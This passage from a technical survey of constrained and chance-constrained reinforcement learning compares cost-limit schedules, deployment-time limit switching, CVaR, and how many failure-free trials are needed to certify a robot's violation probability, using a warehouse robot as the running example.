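They illustrate the need for it with two paths that cross in the middle of a hazard. Each path alone stays within the budget, but a robot that switches from one to the other at the crossing can exceed it, so the robot has to know how it got there. The slack filter described earlier keeps no such record. The record helps only if cost accrues often enough to be informative. The warehouse robot's shortcuts rarely end in a collision, so it would see a full budget on nearly every route unless the designer assigned a cost to the risk of each shortcut instead of to actual collisions.

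Sootla and colleagues propose two ways to control the schedule. The PI version starts from a list of reference limits that the designer has written down in advance. After each round k of training, it compares the reference with the measured cost $c_k$ and corrects the working limit:

$$e_k=d_k^{\text{ref}}-c_k,\qquad d_{k+1}=d_k+\text{clip}\Big(K_p\,e_k+K_i\sum_{i\le k}e_i\Big).$$

The sum covers recent rounds, and "clip" caps the size of a single change. Suppose the reference is 25 and the measured cost is 35. With the step sizes they used on a pendulum task, $K_p=0.01$ and $K_i=0.005$, the working limit falls by 0.15. If the next round also costs 35, it falls by a further 0.2. (The full version also smooths the errors.)

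The Q version needs only a list of possible limits, and it learns when to move between them by Q-learning. Its three actions are to lower the limit one place on the list, keep it or raise it, and it scores them as follows, where the designer decides how wide the middle band is:

| Measured cost | Lower the limit | Keep it | Raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well above the limit | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Near the limit | −1 | 1 | 1 |
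| Well below the limit | −1 | 1 | 2 |

With these scores r and a learning rate l, it updates the value of each action a at each limit s:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-l)\,Q(s,a)+l\,\big(r+\max_b Q(s',b)\big).$$

They tested both versions on a simulated pendulum that has to swing upright without exceeding its budget in any episode. After an initial burst of violations, both had far fewer violating episodes than the same algorithm with a fixed budget. The PI version did better, but it was given a schedule for when to switch. For limits on average cost, neither controller was necessary on the simple tasks tested, because an agent that could see its remaining budget already met the limit almost throughout.

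On the Safety Gym tasks, Sootla and colleagues used a fixed timetable instead of either controller, raising the limit from 10 to 25 in steps of 5, and compared the result with the PID rule at a constant limit of 25. On Goal with the point robot, the scheduled agent was unsafe on 1.77 percent of training steps and the constant-limit agent on 2.51 percent. The five other tasks showed similar reductions. Most of the reduction follows from the schedule itself. An agent that spends equal time at limits of 10, 15, 20 and 25 and just meets each of them averages 17.5 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode, or 1.75 percent, while one that just meets a constant limit of 25 averages 2.5 percent.

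By the end of training, the two kinds of agent were about equally safe. On Goal, the agent with the scheduled limit averaged 24.6 unsafe steps and a return of 25.2, while the agent with the constant limit averaged 25.6 and 26.2. The scheduled agent's final cost was slightly above 25 on three of the six tasks. The schedule made learning less harmful, which matters a great deal for a robot that learns in a real building, but the final limit still determined how the trained agent behaved.

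Sootla and colleagues assume that the agent can solve the task at every limit on the list, so the designer needs to know a workable starting point. This assumption can fail, since gradient ascent got almost no reward on Button at a limit of 10 in Spoor and colleagues' runs. Sootla and colleagues also concede that their method needs more training data, because it learns a series of policies instead of one, and that it doesn't remove the initial burst of violations.

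### Slack and thresholds that move

Skalse and colleagues let the tolerance τ shrink towards zero during training. For example, a designer could start at 0.02 and multiply by 0.99 after every update:

$$\tau_{k+1}=0.99\,\tau_k .$$

In the original warehouse, where each shortcut reduces safety by 0.001, every shortcut passes the filter for the first 298 updates and none passes afterwards. The early slack gives the learner time to improve its estimates before small errors start to affect which action it chooses. But the slack eventually decays to zero, which means strict priority. An owner who wants the robot to arrive on time would have to stop the decay at some positive value, and so would still have to choose a slack.

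Thresholds pose a different difficulty, because a designer with n goals has to set n − 1 of them and needs some idea of the range of each. *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (2022) describes two ways to get that knowledge. Issabekov and Vamplew ran a weighted-sum algorithm first and used its results. Hayes and colleagues (2020) set each threshold dynamically, based on evaluations of the system's previous performance. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* describes this second method as a heuristic used in a setting with several agents, where the number of thresholds had grown very large.

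A designer can use past performance to avoid setting a threshold that no policy can reach, but not to decide what is acceptable. If the warehouse robot's last evaluation showed 0.03 collisions per route and the designer set the threshold there, policies that met it would be compared on punctuality alone, even though the owner wanted 0.01.

### Switching between policies at deployment

Some methods leave the limit open until the system is in use. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, work in the offline setting, where the agent learns from recorded data and never experiments. Their method, CAPS, works like this:

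1. It learns two value functions from the data. $Q^r$ estimates the future reward of an action for an agent that ignores cost, and $Q^c$ estimates the future cost for an agent that ignores reward and minimises cost.
2. It derives a policy from each. It can add further policies from mixtures $Q^r-\lambda_kQ^c$, but two policies did nearly as well as four.
3. At deployment, the user enters a limit κ. At every step each policy proposes an action, and CAPS keeps those for which the cost so far plus $Q^c$ is at most κ.
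4. Among the remaining actions, it takes the one with the highest $Q^r$.
5. If none remain, it takes the action with the lowest $Q^c$.

Suppose the cost limit κ is 25 and the robot has already incurred a cost of 18. The reward-seeking policy proposes an action with an expected future cost of 9, which would bring the total to 27, so CAPS rejects it. The cautious policy's action has an expected future cost of 4, so it passes. If the user raises κ to 30, both actions pass and CAPS chooses the one with the higher expected reward, without any retraining.

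The filter shares a weakness with slack applied at every decision, because $Q^c$ is calculated as if the agent will be as careful as possible from the next step on. In the original warehouse, a shortcut has an expected cost of 0.001, and the cost so far is 0 until the first collision. With κ = 0.01, the filter therefore allows every shortcut until then. The robot takes them all, and its expected number of collisions is about 0.049, nearly five times the limit.

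Chemingui and colleagues' safety theorem allows for this. If the cost estimates are perfect, the expected cost over T steps is at most

$$\max\{V^c,\kappa\}+T\varepsilon,$$

where $V^c$ is the lowest achievable expected cost and ε measures how much luck matters. It is the largest gap between the best achievable future costs of two states that the same action might lead to. If nothing is random, ε is 0 and the policy meets any achievable limit. In the warehouse the same shortcut can end in a collision or not, so ε is 1 and the bound is just over 50 collisions per route.

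CAPS never trains towards a particular limit, so every limit it is tested on is new. Chemingui and colleagues tested versions of it built on two standard algorithms, IQL and SAC+BC, on 38 simulated tasks. They compared these with the constrained decision transformer (CDT), a sequence model that also accepts a limit at deployment. The table gives the number of tasks on which each method met the limit. The larger limit in each row applies to the Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

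| Limits | CAPS with IQL | CAPS with SAC+BC | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 10 | 18 | 15 | 11 |
| 10 and 20 | 28 | 24 | 16 |
| 20 and 40 | 33 | 32 | 20 |
| 40 and 80 | 33 | 35 | 25 |

CAPS met more of the limits than CDT in every comparison, but at the strictest setting it exceeded the limit on more than half of the tasks. Chemingui and colleagues call this reasonable because the benchmark's designers had higher limits in mind. However, a user with a serious hazard needs the method to work at strict limits.

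Their headline result, 34 safe tasks out of 38, is higher than the count for IQL at any single limit. It is based on each task's cost as a fraction of the limit, averaged over the three looser settings in the table. A task on which the robot breaks the strictest limit can therefore still count as safe if the robot stays well below the others.

### Giving the limit to the policy as an input

An agent can also receive the limit as an input, so that one policy behaves differently under different limits. Yao and colleagues' constraint-conditioned policy optimization (2023) does this for agents that learn by interaction. As Chemingui and colleagues describe it, the method estimates values under limits it was not trained on and encodes the limit in the policy.

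CDT learns from recorded data and lets the user choose the cost limit after training. It treats each recorded run as a sequence and learns to predict the next action from recent states and actions, the reward still to come and the cost still to come. At deployment, the user enters the return they want and the cost they allow, and the model produces actions that would typically follow such totals. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) points out two problems. If the user asks for too much return, the model is pushed into situations absent from the data. Few recorded runs also end with a cost close to the limit, so the model has little to imitate where errors turn into violations.

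Their method, Boundary-to-Region, first discards every recorded run whose total cost C exceeds the limit κ. It then relabels the rest by shifting the cost still to come at every step t:

$$\hat C'_t=\hat C_t+(\kappa-C).$$

With κ = 20, a run that cost 12 has all its values raised by 8, so it starts at 20 like every other run. The model then learns from all the safe runs, not just those that cost about 20. Averaged over three cost limits, the model met the limit on 35 of 38 tasks.

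This result provides little evidence about choosing a limit at deployment, because Su and colleagues trained a separate model for each limit. They also ran one smaller test of a single model trained on data relabelled for limits of 10, 20 and 40 together. Each cost below is the reported fraction multiplied by its limit.

| Task | Cost at limit 10 | Cost at limit 20 | Cost at limit 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
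| Driving, easy road with sparse traffic | 4.8 | 22.4 | 28.0 |
| Ball moving in a circle | 9.0 | 15.2 | 15.6 |
| Ant under a speed limit | 7.3 | 10.6 | 12.8 |

The model exceeded its limit once, by 12 percent, and the specialised model for that case exceeded it by 8 percent. On the ball and ant tasks, the model used a smaller share of the limit each time the limit rose, but this lost little because its returns there barely depended on the limit. Su and colleagues tried only the three limits from the training data, so it is still unclear whether the model would follow others, such as 15 or 30.

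They also tried asking CDT for a lower cost than the real limit allows. On a task where a car drives in a circle, requesting 70 percent of the limit cut the cost from 0.90 to 0.61 of the limit with almost no loss of return. On one of the driving tasks, however, the cost stayed between 1.85 and 1.97 times the limit for all requests from 70 to 100 percent. In their main comparison, CDT's cost on the same driving task was 0.75 times the limit. Both results are for the same method at the same limits, so differences between training runs or implementations probably mattered more than how far the requested cost was below the limit.

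Su and colleagues also prove a guarantee that links the margin to the chance of a violation. Write m for the margin, H for the number of steps, $C_{\max}$ for the largest cost of one step, and assume that the model predicts cost without error. Then

$$\Pr(C\le\kappa)\ \ge\ 1-\exp\!\Big(-\frac{m^2}{2HC_{\max}^2}\Big).$$

For an episode of 1,000 steps with costs of 0 or 1, a 95 percent chance of staying within the limit requires a margin of 77, about three times the usual limit of 25. The proof also has a gap, because its favourable case bounds the cost by κ + m/2 rather than κ.

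### Adjusting a risk level from observed violations

A system can also keep correcting itself after deployment. Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021 for prediction intervals, adjusts a working error rate according to the errors that occur. Applied to the warehouse robot, with a target of δ collisions per route, the rule is

$$a_{t+1}=a_t+\eta\,(\delta-v_t),$$

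where $a_t$ is the risk the robot may plan for on route t, η is a step size, and $v_t$ is 1 if the route had a collision and 0 otherwise. Take δ = 0.01 and η = 0.005. A collision lowers the planned risk by 0.00495 and a clean route raises it by 0.00005, so the robot needs 99 clean routes to make up for one collision.

Adding up the rule over T routes gives the guarantee:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}v_t=T\delta+\frac{a_1-a_{T+1}}{\eta}\ \le\ T\delta+1+\frac{a_1}{\eta}.$$

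The inequality holds if the robot never collides when its planned risk is zero or less, since $a_t$ then can't fall below −η. If the robot starts at $a_1=0.01$, it will collide on at most 6 of the first 300 routes and at most 33 of the first 3,000. These bounds don't require knowing how dangerous the shortcuts are. If each one is twice as risky as the robot thinks, the planned risk settles at around 0.005 and the robot takes five shortcuts instead of ten.

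The guarantee covers only the long-run frequency of collisions. It doesn't limit the chance of a collision on any particular route or distinguish a bump from a serious injury. The rule lowers the planned risk only after a collision and otherwise raises it steadily, so after 300 routes without a collision the robot would be planning for a risk of 0.025. If people sometimes walk into the robot even while it waits, the condition behind the inequality fails, and the planned risk may keep falling without bringing collisions down to the target.

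A designer could make the rule less harmful by counting near misses instead of collisions. They would then need to choose a target rate for near misses, a starting level and a step size. With a larger step, the robot adapts faster to a dangerous change in the warehouse, but it also alternates between being too cautious and taking too many risks.

### Who sets the limit at deployment

Chemingui and colleagues' examples of limits that change after training are a spraying drone with a given battery charge and a farm under changing rules on water and nitrogen. The drone's user can read the limit off a gauge, and the farm's user can find it in a regulation. The warehouse owner has no such source for a limit, and postponing the choice until after training doesn't provide one.

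Chemingui and colleagues mention an advantage of letting the user change the limit. Decision makers can try several limits and see the effects without retraining, which takes much less computation than the sweeps used to measure a frontier. But a limit that the user can change is also easier to loosen. Ramirez and colleagues valued stated limits partly because relaxing one is a visible change. If the limit is a field on a screen, a shift manager who is running late can change 0.01 to 0.02 in a moment. The designer could prevent that by capping the values the field accepts, but would then have to choose the cap.

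## What a violation probability means over time, and how many trials can check it

A violation probability δ of 0.01 is incomplete until we specify the period it covers. Suppose the warehouse robot, which makes 50 decisions per route, completes 5,000 routes before its owner replaces it. The 0.01 could apply to one decision (a per-step level), to one route (a joint level, which covers every step of an episode together) or to the robot's whole working life (a lifetime level).

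| δ = 0.01 applies to | Chance per decision | Chance per route | Routes with a collision, out of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| each decision | 1% | 39.5% | about 1,975 |
| each route | 0.02% | 1% | about 50 |
| the whole working life | 0.000004% | 0.0002% | about 0.01 |

The table assumes that every decision is equally risky and that collisions are independent. The chance of at least one violation in n independent episodes is then

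$$1-(1-\delta)^n .$$

If episodes are independent and each has a violation probability of δ = 0.05, the chance of at least one violation over 100 episodes is 99.4 percent. At δ = 0.001, the chance over 1,000 episodes is 63 percent.

If violations are not independent across episodes, the chance of at least one over many episodes can be very different. Suppose one trained policy in twenty has a flaw that causes a violation in every episode, and the other nineteen never cause any. A policy picked at random from the twenty has a 5 percent chance of a violation in the first episode and the same 5 percent chance of at least one over 100 episodes. If we know only that δ is 0.05 per episode, the chance over 100 episodes could be anywhere from 5 to 100 percent.

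The period that a violation probability covers can be very short in a research paper. Peng, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian for Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated car to follow another closely without getting too close. They used δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.001 over 40 steps of 0.1 seconds, or four seconds of driving. An hour contains 900 such periods. If they were independent, δ = 0.001 would allow a 59 percent chance of getting too close at least once an hour.

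### Splitting a joint level across steps

Algorithms often find it easier to limit the risk of each step than the risk of a whole episode. The probability that at least one of two events happens is the sum of their probabilities minus the probability that both happen, so it can't exceed the sum. Applying this repeatedly gives the union bound, or Boole's inequality:

$$\Pr(\text{any of } T \text{ steps is unsafe})\ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Pr(\text{step } t \text{ is unsafe}).$$

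If the violation probability at each of T steps is at most δ/T, these probabilities sum to at most δ. A joint limit of 0.05 over 100 steps therefore becomes 0.0005 per step.

An even split wastes very little of the allowed probability if every step uses its full share and violations are independent, since the joint probability is then 4.88 percent. But *Chance Constraint Tuning for Optimal Power Flow* (2020), which concerns running a power grid within its limits, reports that even splits are typically too conservative, especially when only a few constraints are ever broken or when some are perfectly correlated. Both problems arise for robots, because many steps carry no risk, so their shares go unused, and violations tend to last. If each violation lasts ten steps, a limit of 0.0005 per step allows an average of 0.05 unsafe steps per episode, but only one episode in 200 has a violation, a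 tenth of what the owner allowed.

Risk allocation reassigns the unused shares. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) credits the idea to Ono and Williams (2008) and compares it to dividing up a limited resource. The planner chooses the shares to maximize performance, and they can differ as long as they add up to no more than δ. In the warehouse where the shortcuts save from 5 minutes down to 0.1, splitting 0.01 evenly gives each of the 50 decisions 0.0002. Every shortcut has a risk of 0.001, so the robot always waits. If the planner instead gives 0.001 to each of the ten best shortcuts and nothing to the other 40 decisions, the robot saves 45.5 minutes at the same joint level.

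*Event Constrained Programming* (2025) explains that people usually split risk evenly because optimising the shares tends to make the problem intractable. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) adjusts the shares while the controller runs. A reinforcement learner can allocate risk without choosing shares explicitly. If it trains under a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps, the Lagrange multiplier gives risk the same weight at every decision, so the robot takes risks where they save the most time.

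Even the best allocation counts overlapping violations more than once. *Iterative Decomposition of Joint Chance Constraints in OPF* (2020), also about power grids, makes this objection to both uniform and optimal shares. *Chance Constraint Tuning for Optimal Power Flow* proposes using a single safety margin and repeatedly halving the range of candidate values to find the one that produces the desired joint probability. In reinforcement learning, a designer could assign a cost of 1 only to the first unsafe step of each episode. The expected cost would then equal the joint violation probability, but the agent would learn from a sparse signal, similar to the one that stalled training for Mestres and colleagues.

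### What a cost limit implies about δ

When each unsafe step costs 1 and there is no discounting, the inequality from Wachi and colleagues means that a cost limit of d = 0.05 guarantees a violation probability of at most 0.05. The customary limit of 25 gives no guarantee, because a probability is never greater than 1 anyway.

A limit on δ doesn't guarantee a low cost either. In an episode of T steps, an episode with a violation can have a cost of up to T, so a violation probability of δ allows an expected cost of up to Tδ. With 1,000 steps and δ = 0.05, one episode in twenty could be unsafe from start to finish, for an average cost of 50, twice the customary limit of 25. So a cost limit d can be stricter or looser than a chance constraint, depending on its value. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the cost constraint as more lenient, which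 is true at d = Tδ but not at d = δ.

Eckel and colleagues compared policies with similar average costs but different worst episodes, using only ten test episodes per training run. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) trained policies on Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25 and ran each for 10,000 episodes. When trained using TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier, the four-legged Ant averaged a cost of 29.8 and the point robot on the Goal task averaged 29.3. The Ant's cost never exceeded 100 in an episode, but the point robot's did in 2.1 percent of episodes.

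### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst episodes. The designer chooses a share α, such as the worst 1 percent, and CVaR is the mean cost over that share:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_{\nu}\Big\{\nu+\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,C-\nu)\big]\Big\}.$$

The best ν is the cost that only a share α of episodes exceed, and the second term adds the average amount by which those episodes exceed it. CVaR equals the average cost over all episodes when α = 1 and approaches the worst possible cost as α approaches 0.

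Here are three versions of the warehouse robot, with a cost of 1 for each step spent touching someone:

| Robot's collisions | Violation probability | Expected cost | CVaR, worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step of contact on 1% of routes | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 10 steps of contact on 1% of routes | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1 step of contact on 10% of routes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

The first two robots have the same violation probability, although one stays in contact ten times as long. The last two have the same expected cost, although one has ten times as many collisions. CVaR measures how bad the worst routes are, but it doesn't distinguish the first robot from the third.

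Keeping CVaR, the average cost of the worst share α of episodes, at or below d also keeps the probability of exceeding d at or below α. If more than a share α of episodes had costs above d, every episode in the worst share α would be above d, and so would their average. The designer has to choose both α and d, and estimating CVaR takes a lot of data, since the worst 1 percent of 1,000 episodes is only ten episodes. CVaR also leaves out any harm that the cost signal doesn't measure. For example, a signal that counts steps of contact measures how long a collision lasts but not whether it breaks a bone.

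### Trials without a failure

Suppose a policy's true violation probability is δ or more. The chance that it completes n independent trials without a violation is at most $(1-\delta)^n$. For such a run to support the claim "below δ" at 95 percent confidence, that chance must be no more than 5 percent, so

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\delta)} .$$

| Claim | Failure-free trials needed at 95% confidence |
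|---|---|
| δ below 0.05 | 59 |
| δ below 0.01 | 299 |
| δ below 0.001 | 2,995 |

As a rule of thumb, n clean trials support a violation probability of at most about 3/n. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning robots, gives upper bounds of 13.9 percent after 20 clean trials and 5.8 percent after 50. A lifetime level takes far more trials to check. To support a 1 percent chance of a violation over 5,000 routes, the warehouse robot would need about 1.5 million clean routes, or nearly 300 working lives.

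The 95 percent confidence describes the test, in that a policy that violates on 5 percent of episodes would pass all 59 trials about one time in twenty. A policy with a true violation probability of 0.01, a fifth of the allowed 0.05, still has a 45 percent chance of failing the test by violating at least once in 59 trials.

A test can allow failures if it has more trials. GS and colleagues calculate that showing a violation probability of at most 0.05 with 90 percent confidence takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one, 184 with five and 2,275 with 100. They suggest adding trials only when early results indicate that the policy could still pass. This saves effort, but it weakens the test if the tester checks for a pass along the way. Suppose the tester accepts a policy after 45 clean trials and otherwise continues to 77, where one failure is allowed. A policy that violates on exactly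 5 percent of episodes then passes 14.5 percent of the time, instead of the intended 10 percent. To avoid this, the tester has to fix the number of trials in advance or use a method that allows for repeated checks.

A small allowed violation probability δ also causes trouble during training. Peng and colleagues estimated the probability of staying safe from 4,096 simulated runs. At δ = 0.001, a policy exactly at the limit would violate in about four of them, and chance could easily make that one or eight. They also note that the multiplier λ recovers slowly from an overshoot. A policy that is unsafe in 10 percent of runs adds 0.099 to the accumulated error at each update, while a perfectly safe one subtracts only 0.001, so undoing one such unsafe update takes 99 perfectly safe ones. To limit this, they slow or stop the accumulation when the error is large.

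### Hardware tests and training runs

If a route takes an hour, 299 test routes take 37 eight-hour days, and 2,995 take about a year. Robot builders usually run far fewer trials, and trials on hardware may not be independent. *Physical AI* mentions shared setups, shared operators and continuous operation as causes of dependence. If someone repeats the same 20 arrangements of people and boxes three times each, the 60 clean trials may count as only 20 independent trials. The upper bound on the violation probability would then be 13.9 percent instead of 4.9 percent.

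A better formula can slightly reduce the number of trials needed. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. The resulting bound is always tighter than the standard exact bound, Clopper–Pearson, and noticeably tighter when there are few trials. After 59 clean trials, drawing 0.5 lowers the upper bound on failure from 5.0 to 3.8 percent. But two testers with identical results can get different bounds, which is awkward when the bound is used to decide whether a robot may work near people.

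Comparing two policies takes even more trials. *Physical AI* calculates that distinguishing a 60 percent success rate from a 70 percent one takes about 356 independent trials per policy, for a test with 5 percent significance and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

Each training run provides only one trial for estimating how often the training method produces a safe policy, however many times that run's policy is tested. In *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), where language models set up the training of robot policies, ten successes in ten independent runs give a 95 percent interval of 0.72 to 1.00 for the success rate. By the formula above, three safe runs out of three are consistent with a failure rate of up to 63 percent, and ten out of ten with up to 26 percent. A designer who plans to deploy one policy can test it, but one who plans to retrain for every new warehouse has to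 test each new policy or run many more training seeds.

GS and colleagues illustrate both kinds of evidence. They trained one policy per algorithm and task, from a single seed, and accepted it if the upper bound on its failure probability was at most 0.05. An episode failed if the robot didn't complete the task or if the cost exceeded 100. They had tested each policy under nine levels of noise, so they used the union bound again and gave each test a ninth of the permitted 10 percent error. The results without noise for TRPO with a multiplier were as follows:

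| Task | Observed failures | Upper bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.81% | 1.04% | accept |
| Point robot, Goal | 2.87% | 3.28% | accept |
| Car, Goal | 4.60% | 5.10% | reject |

The car failed the test even though its observed rate was below 5 percent. Without the correction for nine tests, its bound would have been about 4.9 percent and it would have passed.

These decisions apply only to the conditions and budget tested. When GS and colleagues added 5 percent noise to the point robot's observations, its failure rate rose from 2.9 to 38.9 percent. The budget also matters, and the one tested, 100, was four times the cost limit used in training. Under small adversarial disturbances, the Ant's average upper bound was 0.03 with a budget of 100, but 0.38 with a budget of 50 and 0.80 with 25. A statement that a violation probability is below 0.05 therefore needs to specify both the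 period and what counts as a violation.

### Accepting a policy only with a certificate

Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, build this kind of check into learning. Their constraint is that the discounted total cost C may exceed a budget d with a probability of at most δ. Their first algorithm works for problems with a finite number of states and a simulator that can start from any of them:

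1. For every state and action, it draws N possible next states from the simulator.
2. From these samples, it builds a set of transition probabilities that are consistent with the data.
3. For each policy, it works backwards from the end of the episode to find the highest violation probability that any of these transition probabilities allows. To do so, it keeps track of the remaining budget, much like the safety state that Sootla and colleagues added.
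4. Among the policies whose worst-case probability is below δ by a small margin, it returns the one with the highest estimated return.
5. If there is none, it returns "unresolved".

The same samples from step 1 can be used for all policies at once. Testing each policy separately would require either collecting new data for each or dividing the permitted error among them, and the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states.

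Lu and Yi tested the certificate method on a simulated 14-node power grid with a battery, where the cost C measures how badly the transmission lines are overloaded. The constraint allowed a 15 percent chance that C exceeds 0.30. They compared the method with one that limits the expected cost to δd = 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045. By Markov's inequality, this limit guarantees the chance constraint, but it excludes some policies that also satisfy it. With up to 1,000 samples per state and action, the certificate method returned "unresolved" in every trial. With 1,500 it returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials, and with 5,000 it found the best allowed policy in all 60. The expected-cost method returned nothing until it had 20,000 samples, and even with perfect knowledge of the grid its return would be 0.2 percent lower.

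The gain was larger in a made-up problem with δ = 0.13 and eight decisions between a safe and a risky action. The certificate method's average return was 4.40 with the largest sample, almost equal to the best possible, compared with 3.91 for the expected-cost method. Every policy the certificate method produced in either problem satisfied its chance constraint.

The second algorithm learns from whole trajectories, without estimating transition probabilities. After training, it tests one candidate on new trajectories and accepts it if the observed violation rate plus a margin of ρ/2 is at most δ. The number of test trajectories for one constraint is

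$$M=\Big\lceil\frac{2\ln(2/\zeta)}{\rho^2}\Big\rceil ,$$

where ζ is the permitted chance of error. With ζ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.0035, M is 602,267. The candidate violated on 12.62 percent of them, and adding 0.175 gives 12.79 percent, below the level of 13 percent, so the algorithm accepted it.

The test is this large because the candidate is close to the limit. With an exact binomial bound, roughly 20,000 trajectories would have been enough to accept the same observed rate, but the larger test also makes it likely that any policy at least 0.35 percentage points below the limit will pass. For the warehouse robot, with δ = 0.01 and a ρ of 0.002, the formula requires about 1.8 million routes, which is feasible in a fast simulator but not in a real warehouse.

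Lu and Yi list several limitations of their algorithms. The first assumes that each action has only a small, known number of possible next states and that a planner can solve the resulting optimisation problem. Its guarantee covers only deterministic policies. The second doesn't guarantee that training will produce an acceptable policy. It used 168 million training trajectories on the eight-decision problem, and the accepted policy earned 4.30, while the best deterministic policy earned 4.40.

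"Unresolved" can mean that no policy meets the limit or that the data are too few to show that one does. Collecting more data helps only in the second case. Raising δ far enough will always get the algorithm to return a policy, but δ then depends on how much data the owner could collect.

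## Violation probabilities used in robotics, and whether controllers meet them

The warehouse owner permits a 1 percent chance of a collision per route. Robotics researchers have set permitted violation probabilities from zero to 80 percent, over periods from two-thirds of a second to a whole movement. They measured the resulting violation rate in some cases and assumed it in others.

Some groups trained their robots by reinforcement learning. Peng, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian*, returned to the car-following task and added a real wheeled robot that had to avoid a moving obstacle. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)*, taught a surgical robot to tie knots. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement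 Learning via Hierarchical Adaptive Chance-Constraint Safeguards*, trained an arm to pick fruit beside a moving obstacle and a humanoid to reach for fruit.

Others used a planner, which computes each movement from a model of the robot and its surroundings. In *Chance-Constrained Optimization in Contact-Rich Systems for Robust Manipulation*, Shirai, Jha and colleagues (2022) planned how to push and slide objects. In *CC-VPSTO*, Brudermüller, Berger and colleagues (2025) moved a robot arm across a conveyor belt.

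| Study | Task | Period | Level | Rate obtained | Tested on | Reason for the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2021 | car following | 4 seconds | 0.1 | 0.084 to 0.118, depending on settings | simulation | none stated |
| Peng and colleagues, 2021 | car following | 4 seconds | 0.001 | within the level, by their account | simulation | none stated |
| Peng and colleagues, 2021 | wheeled robot, moving obstacle | 10 seconds | 0.01 | not measured | hardware | none stated |
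| Thananjeyan and colleagues, 2020 | steering round obstacles | 15-step plan | 0 | no violations | simulation | safety comes before success |
| Thananjeyan and colleagues, 2020 | knot-tying | 10-step plan | 0.2 | occasional violations in training | hardware | some risk helps the robot explore |
| Shirai and colleagues, 2022 | cart and pole between soft walls | 0.66 seconds | 0.2, 0.1, 0.02 | 0.147, 0.085, 0.020 | simulation | range for comparison |
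| Shirai and colleagues, 2022 | sliding box | 0.66 seconds | 0.5 to 0.002 | 0.080 to 0.010 | simulation | range for comparison |
| Shirai and colleagues, 2022 | two arms moving a box | 0.66 seconds | 0.5 to 0.2 | 0.419 to 0.217 | simulation | range for comparison |
| Chen and colleagues, 2023 | fruit picking, reaching | all future steps | 0.2 | 0.24 and 0.28 collisions per episode | hardware | best balance of four values tried |
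| Brudermüller and colleagues, 2025 | passing an obstacle of uncertain position | one movement | 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.026, 0.086, 0.164 | simulation | range for comparison |
| Brudermüller and colleagues, 2025 | crossing a conveyor belt | 3-second plan, renewed 3 times a second | several, including 0.1 and 0.2 | low at every level | hardware | range for comparison |

### Training to a stated level

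In the car-following task, the simulated car has to stay more than 2 metres behind the car in front for four seconds. The algorithm sets the Lagrange multiplier λ using the proportional and integral terms of the PID rule, but replaces the excess cost with the shortfall, the amount by which the share of safe simulated runs falls below 1 − δ. It multiplies the current shortfall by 15 and the accumulated shortfall by 0.6. Suppose δ = 0.1 and the policy is safe in 80 percent of runs. The current shortfall of 0.1 contributes 1.5 to λ, but the accumulated shortfall grows by only 0.03, because the algorithm counts shortfalls between 0.05 and 0.2 at 30 percent of their size. If only 60 percent of runs are safe, the current shortfall contributes 4.5 and the accumulated shortfall doesn't grow.

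Peng and colleagues give each step a smooth score, close to 1 at a safe distance and close to 0 otherwise, and multiply the scores over the run. They use the gradient of this product to improve the policy, because a small change to the policy usually leaves the number of safe runs unchanged. With this gradient, the policy reached the required safety at least five times faster than with a standard method that learns from samples alone.

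The policy's violation rate ended close to its target level, but not always below it. The experiments at δ = 0.1 covered 13 combinations of settings, with five runs each. The average violation rate was between 8.4 and 11.8 percent, and above 10 percent for six of the 13. The method aims at the level itself because a policy that stays well below it gives up reward. A designer who needs a rate of at most 10 percent should therefore train for a lower level. With the best settings, the rate varied by 1.8 percentage points between runs. If that is a standard deviation, the margin calculation used earlier for cost limits gives a training level of about 7 percent.

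They also trained a policy for δ = 0.01 and ran it on a real wheeled robot. They treated the robot and the obstacle as circles with a radius of 40 centimetres, whose centres must stay more than 90 centimetres apart for ten seconds. A violation therefore means a gap of 10 centimetres or less, which may not be a collision. Over an hour of independent ten-second periods, δ = 0.01 would allow a 97 percent chance of at least one violation.

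The test covered five scenarios, and in two of them the experimenters deliberately steered the obstacle at the robot or blocked its way. The robot turned aside or waited. They didn't measure a violation rate, and even five runs without a violation would only support an upper bound of 45 percent on that rate. They write that the robot kept the specified distance "in most time", which suggests that it sometimes came closer.

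The 1 percent is therefore an assumption about the real robot. It applies to a model whose noise Peng and colleagues set "by experience instead of estimation" and in which the obstacle roughly keeps its course, so it doesn't cover an obstacle that deliberately blocks the robot.

### Rejecting plans and correcting actions

The surgical robot in Thananjeyan and colleagues' study learns how its own arm moves, from 100 demonstrations and then from its own attempts. At each step it does the following:

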